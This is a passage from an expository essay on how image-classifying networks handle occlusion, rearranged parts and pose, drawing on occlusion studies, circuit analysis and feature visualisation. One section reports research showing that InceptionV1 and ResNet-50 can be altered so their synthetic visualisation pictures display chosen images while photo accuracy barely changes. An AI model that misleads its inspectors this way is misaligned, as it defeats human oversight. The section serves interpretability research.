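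Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, found that people recognised objects better through holes in a black surface than from similar fragments shown without the surface. Presumably people can see that the surface is hiding the rest of the object, a cue that fragmented reconstructions lack.

### A correct label with a changed response

As with the turned jeep, the label can stay correct while the response changes a lot. Naseer and colleagues went a step further and correlated each network's late code for the original photograph with its code for the version with missing squares:

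| Network | 25% missing | 50% missing | 75% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The transformers' codes change much less than ResNet-50's, but they do change, particularly when most of the picture is missing.

Correlation does not measure a class unit's response. It ignores the overall size of a code, so if covering the goose halved every number in the code, the correlation would be 1 even though the goose unit's weighted sum *w* · *h* would also halve. The code can also change without affecting that sum, so only the unit's raw score, with and without the fence post, would show whether it is invariant.

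King and colleagues report another sign that occlusion can change a network's processing even when its answer stays correct. They used Grad-CAM++, which maps the image regions that contributed to a network's answer, on photographs that the network classified correctly in every condition. ViT-B/16, a transformer, had 71 such photographs, and ResNet-101 had only 18. They compared the regions with roughly the top fifth of the values in each map. With black bars added, ViT-B/16's final-layer maps marked only 28% of the regions they had marked without bars, not much more than the 20% expected by chance. The figure for ResNet-101 was 58%.

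The network with far more correct answers also had less stable maps. King and colleagues warn that these maps seem to explain ResNet's answers better than ViT's, and some of the instability may come from the mapping method. I would not put much weight on the 28% itself, but it is a good reason not to infer a stable response from a stable label.

A test of AlexNet provides more direct evidence. Tang and colleagues showed the network parts of 325 objects through small, randomly placed windows and examined the codes in its seventh layer. This is one of the layers from which Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed several flamingos. On a two-dimensional map of the codes, partial objects of different kinds lay closer to one another than to whole objects of their own kind. Such maps can distort distances, but a classifier trained on the codes of whole objects also did much worse on partial ones. This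 suggests that the seventh-layer code is not highly invariant to losing parts of the object.

### Small pieces and what they add

In the same experiment, people chose the correct category out of five 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. AlexNet and several later convolutional networks did worse than people whenever less than 40% of the object was visible.

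People's advantage depended on having time to process the image. A noise pattern shown immediately after the image impaired recognition of partial objects much more than of whole ones. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* cites recordings in which object-selective responses in the brain emerge about 50 to 100 milliseconds later for occluded objects. As with unusual poses, human vision may need more than one pass to recognize occluded objects.

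Several visible fragments are not one part alone. The BagNet, a network that Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, comes closer to isolating single parts because it evaluates each small patch without reference to the rest of the image. It is a modified ResNet-50 whose patches are 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. For each class, it gives every patch a score and averages the scores:

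$$f(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} e(x_p)$$

Here *x<sub>p</sub>* is one of the *P* patches and *e*(*x<sub>p</sub>*) is its evidence for the class. The average doesn't depend on where the patches are.

With 17-pixel patches, the network's top five guesses included the correct class 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet's. With 33-pixel patches, they included it 87.6% of the time. Small pieces in no particular order are therefore enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. Some of the useful pieces don't belong to the object. For the tench, a large fish, they include fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often hold up their catch in photographs. Covering the fish but not the fingers would leave some of the evidence visible.

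Under this formula, occlusion can change a unit's response without changing the predicted label. Moving intact patches around doesn't change the average. Replacing a patch with one that carries no evidence lowers the response by exactly *e*(*x<sub>p</sub>*)/*P*, regardless of what else is visible, so the response can't be invariant to losing a part that contributes to it. One patch on an otherwise neutral background gives only its small share of the response, but that may be enough for the right label if no other class receives more.

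The BagNet also shows how a network with no tolerance to occlusion could produce fragmented reconstructions. When patches don't overlap, the best content for one doesn't depend on the others, so a search would favor the most bicycle-like patch everywhere. Brendel and Bethge observe that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one. The BagNet is a working example of the earlier Unit A with AlexNet's accuracy, and its bicycle response would drop whenever something covered a wheel.

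Brendel and Bethge covered separate squares of an image, first one at a time and then all together, to test whether ordinary networks add up evidence much as BagNets do. If covering either wheel of a bicycle lowers a BagNet's score by 3, covering both lowers it by 6, provided the wheels are far enough apart. The score of a unit that needs only one wheel would stay the same with one wheel covered but fall a lot with both covered.

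Across images, the sum of VGG-16's separate losses closely tracked its joint loss when the squares were more than about 30 pixels across. Its class scores therefore depend largely on separate contributions from different places, which is evidence against the kind of redundancy that would let a unit tolerate hidden parts. However, the measure was a correlation, which would be perfect even if the joint loss were always half the sum, so hiding extra parts could still have diminishing effects. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts.

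### Parts in the wrong places

VGG-16 also classifies images well when their parts are rearranged. Brendel and Bethge used an algorithm that turns a photograph into a texture, roughly preserving which local features it contains but not where they are. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on these textures, while people found many of them very hard to recognise. The comparison favours VGG-16 somewhat, because the algorithm matches statistics of hidden-layer features and is known to work poorly with ResNets. Even so, the result is good evidence that VGG-16, the network behind some of the scrambled goose images, often doesn't need an object's parts to be in the right places to recognise it.

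Cutting objects up avoids this complication. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and joined the halves again. The resulting "Frankensteins" kept their local features but had the wrong overall configuration. eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing* reports that they confused people but not the networks. Changes meant to make the networks more brain-like didn't help, according to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022).

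Silhouettes are very different from the photographs these networks were trained on. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* mentions an earlier finding that networks classified only about 40% of silhouettes correctly. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape also changes nothing, as Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*.

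Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, worked with photographs from 16 categories. They cut each one into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the squares. In separate conditions, they smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves strong edges, or removed the colour. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and networks kept:

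| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| Swin | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

People kept nearly all of their accuracy after the coarse shuffle, although anyone can see that the animal is in pieces. Correct naming therefore shows only that the pieces contain enough information to identify the animal, not that people are insensitive to how the pieces are arranged.

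The fine shuffle has a different problem, because it damages the parts as well as moving them. In an image 224 pixels across, only about 3% of the possible 33-pixel patches fit entirely inside one square of the 6 by 6 grid, compared with about 44% for the 3 by 3 grid. Even a BagNet, which ignores arrangement, would lose most of its intact patches. ResNet-50's drop to 28% could therefore come from damage to the parts rather than their new positions. Burgert and colleagues describe a reliance on "local shape", which fits this reading.

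Burgert and colleagues mainly dispute the conclusion that Geirhos and colleagues drew from their texture-shape conflict images. They object that the supposed texture also included colour and pieces of outline, that it filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. When they smoothed the texture instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy, so they conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

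The objections to the conflict images are convincing, but the ranking of shape above texture is less secure. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The networks may have lost less accuracy from smoothing than from shuffling partly because smoothing removed less of the texture than shuffling removed of the shape. The dispute matters less for fragmented reconstructions, because a unit that relies on local shape and one that relies on texture could both respond to scattered pieces of a goose.

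Training makes a large difference, as the two ResNet-50s in the table show. *The Shape of Events (2026)* reports a change in the other direction for VGG-16, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and RepLKNet. After training intended to make them rely more on edges, they lost accuracy faster than the ordinary versions as the shuffled squares became smaller. The paper calls this pattern, first seen in ResNet-34, direct evidence that the networks rely on large-scale shape. But smaller squares also cut more edges, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as the 6 by 6 shuffle.

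### The same pieces, two different objects

Doshi and colleagues designed a test in which rearranging the parts of an image changes the correct answer. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly, which would happen less than 2% of the time by guessing.

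If none of a network's class units depended on the arrangement of the patches, the wolf and the elephant would get identical scores and the same label, so the network could be right about at most one. When a network labels both correctly, at least one of its class units must therefore depend on the arrangement. BagNets, which could use edges that happen to form where patches meet, stayed near chance, which suggests that such edges don't give the answer away. A failure doesn't prove that the class units ignore the arrangement, because a unit's response can change without changing the label.

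A ViT-B/16 trained on class labels solved 23.6% of the pairs. SigLIP, which has the same basic architecture but learned from images and captions, solved 77.8%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. DINOv2-B, which learned without labels, solved 61.1%. So the tolerance for shuffled patches that Naseer and colleagues found in transformers is not a fixed property of transformers.

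Adversarial training hardly affected the anagram scores, even though it had made metamers much easier for people to recognise. A network can apparently lose many of the equivalences that people don't share without becoming more sensitive to how an object's parts fit together.

The 86 networks in this study include AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNets, ConvNeXt and several families of transformers, among them CLIP, SigLIP2, EVA-CLIP and DINOv2. The occlusion experiments cover fewer of the newer kinds of network. They include ConvNeXt, ViT, DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, but mostly in versions trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so they provide little evidence about how DINOv2 or SigLIP respond when part of an object is hidden.

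The anagram scores also suggest comparing reconstructions from SigLIP and from the ViT-B/16 trained on labels, using the same search for both. If insensitivity to arrangement is the main cause of the fragments, SigLIP should produce more coherent animals. If both models produce scattered heads, the search is probably the larger cause.

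## Evidence from the network's connections

The tests so far have compared a network's input images with its outputs. Anyone who has the network can also read its weights and work out how a unit computes its response. This matters because two units can give the same scores to every image tried so far and still compute them differently. For example, one might add up loose parts of the animal, while the other has a separate detector for each view.

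In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took this approach with InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They use "circuit" to mean a group of units and the weights that connect them. In such a network, the connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, such as 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. Activity in the earlier unit raises the later unit's output where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative.

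Some of InceptionV1's early units, for example, respond to curves at a particular angle and receive input from simpler curve detectors. The positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, so the unit responds when the simpler detectors are active all along that curve. Detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same positions.

### Two pathways for a dog's head

ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 uses many units to recognise them. One circuit spans four layers and ends in units that respond to a dog's head whether it faces left or right. Olah and colleagues describe how it works:

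1. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one with detectors for left-facing heads and the other with matching detectors for right-facing heads.
2. At each layer, the two pathways inhibit each other through negative weights, which sharpens the difference between left and right.
3. Some units along the way detect a head together with a neck. Their weights are positive only where the head is on the correct side.
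4. The final units receive positive weights from both pathways. The positive regions of the two grids extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snout ends up in the same place whichever way the head faces.

Olah and colleagues call the last step "unioning over cases". The circuit surprised them because the network could have reached the same tolerance more easily by detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any order.

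A simplified version shows how the two designs differ. Let *l* and *r* be the outputs of the left-facing and right-facing detectors, and suppose that each subtracts the other's output before the final unit adds the results:

$$u = \max(0,\,l-r) + \max(0,\,r-l)$$

A jumble unit, by contrast, works like the earlier counting unit. With invented numbers, the two units respond as follows:

| Image | *l* | *r* | Union unit | Jumble unit |
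|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Head facing right | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Parts arranged half for left, half for right | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Head facing the camera | 4 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Photographs of dogs in profile can't distinguish these units, but their weights can.

The weights also help show whether a unit has one tolerant feature or combines several separate ones, which the varied images left open. This dog-head unit appears to combine separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads. The unit does tolerate a change in pose, and the circuit shows how.

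Olah and colleagues synthesised an image to excite the same unit and remark that the image's geometry is "not possible", although it is informative about what the unit detects. Yet the circuit that feeds this unit includes detectors that respond to a head only when it is on the correct side of the neck. An impossible arrangement in a reconstruction therefore doesn't mean that the network is insensitive to how parts are arranged.

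### How much pose the circuit covers

Olah and colleagues call the unit "pose-invariant", but the circuit they describe handles only left- and right-facing heads. In AlexNet's fifth layer, channels that tolerated a left-right flip often didn't tolerate a quarter turn. In the simplified circuit above, a head facing the camera excites both detectors equally and the responses cancel. The inhibition in the real network may be much weaker, but a unit that combines two profiles could still respond poorly to the view between them.

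Parts of a head also influence the later units through more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways. Olah and colleagues mention these connections in a note but don't say how much of the response they account for. If the direct connections account for most of it, the unit could behave rather like the jumble unit after all.

A dog-head detector also differs from the class unit for a breed, which combines heads with many other features. Görgün and colleagues studied such features using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a unit's output among the earlier units according to how much each contributed. For each of three ImageNet classes, they picked out the three channels in the last hidden layer that contributed most. For a dog class, these appeared to detect legs, ears and fur of a particular colour. A class unit that adds up such contributions could respond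 less when something hides the legs, even if every head detector beneath it keeps responding as the head turns. But three channels are only a small part of a class unit's input, and Görgün and colleagues inferred what the channels detect partly from synthetic pictures.

The dog-head circuit has a similar weakness. A weight between two units is hard to interpret without knowing what each unit detects, and Olah and colleagues learned that from synthetic pictures and the photographs that activated each unit most. The weights therefore add to the evidence from the pictures but don't replace it.

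### What has been checked since

Olah and colleagues tested their account of the curve detectors more thoroughly than their account of the dog heads. They drew artificial curves with different angles and curvatures, and rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and the next one started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand from their own description, and it behaved much like the original. This is a demanding test, because a detector built from a description that left out something essential should not have worked.

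For the dog heads, they suggested rendering a 3D model from different angles and planned to edit the weights. If their account is right, removing the connections from the left-facing pathway should greatly reduce the final unit's response to left-facing heads and leave its response to right-facing heads roughly unchanged. If both responses fell by about the same amount, the description of two separate cases would be wrong.

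Later researchers became more doubtful about studying one unit at a time. Olah and colleagues had already found that InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer but spreads the car feature over several units in the next, most of which mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition. It lets a network represent more features than it has units, but a single unit's weights then belong to several features.

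Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, analysed combinations of units instead. The method feeds InceptionV1 32 versions of each image (16 rotations and their mirror images) and records the code at the matching point in each version. A second network then learns a dictionary of features by predicting the codes for all 32 versions from the code for the original image alone. Each feature therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version, and comparing the blocks reveals the feature's symmetries. If the block for a half turn matches the block for no turn, the layer represents that feature in the same way after a half turn.

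The blocks of a curve feature matched again only after a full turn, while those of a line feature also matched after a half turn, as expected from the shape of a line. Features also formed clearer families than with a standard dictionary method. No one had to choose the features or guess their symmetries in advance, which is a considerable advantage over inspecting units by hand.

Gorton applied the method to only one early layer, well before the layers that contain the dog-head units. The 32 versions also don't include rotations in depth, which would require videos or rendered views.

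### A network altered to give false pictures

Olah and colleagues argue that a synthetic picture establishes a causal link, because the search adds everything in the picture to make the unit respond more strongly. That is true of the picture itself, but *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the picture can be completely uninformative about how the same unit responds to photographs.

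Geirhos and colleagues altered InceptionV1 by adding a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that appear during a search. The two are easy to tell apart because a search starts from noise and never produces anything much like a photograph. When the classifier detects a photograph, the altered unit behaves like the original, for example by responding to feathers. When it detects an image from a search, the unit responds to something else, such as a doughnut, so the search produces a doughnut. They could make the units display any pattern they chose, including the Mona Lisa. Altering every class unit reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

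A second method added units to ResNet-50 and needed no classifier. The added units are inactive for photographs and become active only when the response is unusually strong, as it usually was during the searches. All 512 units in one layer then gave nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

The second method relies on synthetic pictures exciting units much more than photographs do. Görgün and colleagues measured weaker responses to such pictures in the same network, which seems to conflict with this, but the two teams used different units and procedures, so both results could be correct.

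Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a detector for synthetic images, and Geirhos and colleagues present these networks mainly as a proof of concept. They don't suggest that anyone tampered with AlexNet's goose unit. But the altered networks show that a picture can cause a unit to respond without showing how the unit responds to photographs. The doughnut excites the feather unit only through connections that photographs leave inactive. Someone could find those connections by tracing the unit's inputs, but not by looking only at the pictures.

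### Do synthetic images and photographs activate the same units?

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a milder version of the same problem in an unaltered InceptionV1. If a synthetic picture for the cat unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. They therefore compared codes in every layer, using a correlation based on the ranking of the units' outputs. They scaled the result so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and photographs of different classes score 0:

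$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.50, a cat and an aeroplane at 0.30, and a synthetic cat and a cat photograph at 0.34. The score is then (0.34 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.2.

The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In those first two thirds, the activations for a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a pizza as to those for a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images don't explain how networks process natural images. They add that even a high correlation wouldn't prove that the two kinds of image were processed along the same path.

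The finding is important, but the test doesn't fully support the conclusion. The correlation covers every unit in a layer, including many that have little effect on the cat score. A photograph of a cat on a lawn activates units for grass, and a synthetic picture with no lawn doesn't, which lowers the correlation even if the cat unit ignores grass. Görgün and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ear-detecting unit. A photograph strongly activated earlier units that responded to the ears and others that responded to the background, but only those that responded to the ears contributed to the ear unit's output. Weighting each unit by its contribution before comparing the codes would better test whether synthetic and natural images excite the cat unit for the same reasons.

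In the deep layers, the pictures that Görgün and colleagues made in 2025 produce activity closer to that of photographs. On a two-dimensional map of codes for five dog breeds, their pictures landed in the middle of the correct breed's photographs, while pictures from one of the older methods collapsed to a single point far from any photograph of a dog. This result partly follows from their method, which searches for pictures that match the activity photographs produce. Pictures from another method, DeepInversion, also landed among the right photographs, although people would struggle to see a dog in them. A picture's code in a late layer can therefore resemble a photograph's even when the picture doesn't look natural.

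### What a maximum leaves undetermined

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a user could be guaranteed to predict a unit's behaviour from pictures. In their theory, a perfect search gives the user the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with the values of those responses. The user then has to predict the unit's response *f*(*x*) to any other image from this information.

A user who always guesses the midpoint between the two extremes can never be wrong by more than

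$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of using the two images and two responses can guarantee a smaller error than the midpoint guess if the user knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network, even one trained to fit its data as well as possible. For every such unit, there is another with the same images and responses for which the method does no better than the midpoint guess. The user can't even reliably tell whether a new image will score closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

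Knowing that the unit is simple hardly helps. Suppose that two units each add up evidence for a head, *h*, and for a body, *b*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$f(h,b) = 0.9h + 0.1b \qquad\qquad g(h,b) = 0.1h + 0.9b$$

The units *f* and *g* both score 1 when the head and the body are fully visible and 0 when neither is, so a perfect search returns the same two images and scores for each. If something hides the body completely, *f* still outputs 0.9 but *g* outputs only 0.1. The weights directly show that *f* is nearly invariant to this occlusion and *g* isn't, a difference that can't be seen in the identical images.

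There are a few exceptions. The pictures are reliable for a unit whose output never changes, or for one that is a straight-line function of a single number. They can also show which extreme a new score will be closer to if the user knows a small enough limit *L* on how quickly the response can change:

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

The theorem is about worst-case guarantees. It allows any image as the new input, including noise, and compares a unit with every other function of the same type, even those that training is very unlikely to produce. Pictures could therefore still be quite useful for predicting how ordinary units respond to ordinary photographs.

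It also assumes that the user has only the two extremes. More pictures would help, but a similar argument applies to any finite set of images, since an arbitrary function can do anything between the tested points. Even rendering a jeep in steps of 10 degrees relies on the reasonable assumption that the response doesn't change sharply at 5 degrees. Pictures are weaker evidence than direct tests because they differ so much from photographs that this assumption supports very few conclusions about how the network responds to photographs.

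Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic pictures to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. Mahendran and Vedaldi's remark about occlusion and pose is a good hypothesis by that standard.

### Equal scores for images of different classes

Even a complete list of the images that excite a unit equally would need interpretation, because many of them may show something else. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this by building a network that discards no information. It turns an image into a code with as many numbers as the image has, and every step is reversible. It classifies using only the first 1,000 numbers, which are the class scores. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, about the same as VGG19's 28.7%.

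Jacobsen and colleagues used this network to make the images mentioned earlier, which look like one photograph but have the class scores of another. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from the other and ran the network backwards. They used no search, so these images can't be optimisation artefacts. An ordinary ResNet-152 can't be run backwards, but a gradient search found images with approximately the same property.

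They trace much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the relevant evidence. If a goose's beak is enough to identify it in the training photographs, the loss doesn't require the scores to depend on its feet as well.

They tested this explanation by training networks on pictures of handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel revealed the digit. Networks trained with cross-entropy made almost no errors while the pixel was present, but when the researchers removed it, their invertible network got 57% wrong. Adding a penalty for leaving information about the class in the numbers that the classifier ignores reduced the error to 35%. With ordinary digits, changing the ignored numbers had previously turned one digit into another without affecting the scores, but with the penalty it changed only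 the digit's style. This is the kind of invariance that Mahendran and Vedaldi had in mind, but producing it took a special loss, and the images were very simple.

### Connected sets, and what connects them

A continuous series of images with a steady response, like the image families that Bashiri and colleagues learned for neurons, is better evidence of invariance than four separate pictures of wheels. But the invertible network shows that a connected set of images isn't enough to establish invariance. If its 1,000 scores stay fixed, the remaining numbers can change smoothly between any two sets of values, and running the network backwards turns this into a smooth series of images (provided pixel values can go outside their usual range). Any two images with the same scores are therefore connected, including one of a goose and one that looks like a dog.

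In ordinary networks, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for such paths by starting from one photograph and moving towards another. One of their examples starts from a goose and heads for a Scottish terrier. If Δ is the difference between the terrier and the current image, and *g* is the gradient of the loss for the goose class, each step is a fraction η of what remains of Δ after removing the part that lies along the gradient:

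$$\eta\left(\Delta - \frac{\Delta\cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

In a two-pixel image, if Δ is (3, 4) and the gradient points along the second pixel, the step moves in the direction (3, 0). To first order, this step doesn't change the network's confidence. A small correction then compensates for any loss of confidence, and the procedure stops if confidence falls too far.

With a standard ResNet-50, the path ended at an image that looked just like the terrier, but the network still confidently classified it as a goose. Across about 1,000 starting photographs with five targets each, the final images typically differed from their targets by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. The network's confidence also stayed high along the straight line between the starting photograph and the final image, averaging 0.96. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the set as star-like, with the photograph in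 the centre and arms reaching towards images of other classes.

Images that the network assigns to the same class are not always connected in this way. A standard adversarial attack altered a photograph so that the network assigned it to another class. The network was confident in that class for both the altered photograph and a real one from the class, but its confidence fell almost to zero on the straight line between them. A curved path might still exist. The confidence values are also softmax probabilities, not raw scores, so the star shape may not hold for images with nearly equal scores.

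Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, which suggests fewer strange equivalences. But when Balasubramanian and colleagues sampled the triangles between a photograph and two of its final images, confidence in the original class averaged 0.83 for a robust ResNet-50 and 0.56 for a standard one. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, also reports that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to changes that alter an image's true class but not the network's prediction. These results can all be true because searches from noise mostly find images resembling static. Robust training seems to remove many of those images, but it also makes the network less responsive to changes around a photograph, including some that matter.

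What the images along a path show therefore matters more than whether a path exists. The image halfway along the straight line from the goose to the false terrier is a double exposure of the two, which isn't a pose of anything. A path would support invariance to pose only if every image on it showed a goose at an intermediate angle and kept the unit's raw score within a stated range. Based on the dog-head circuit, a gap in such a path might appear where the animal faces the camera, since the left and right detectors may inhibit each other most evenly there.
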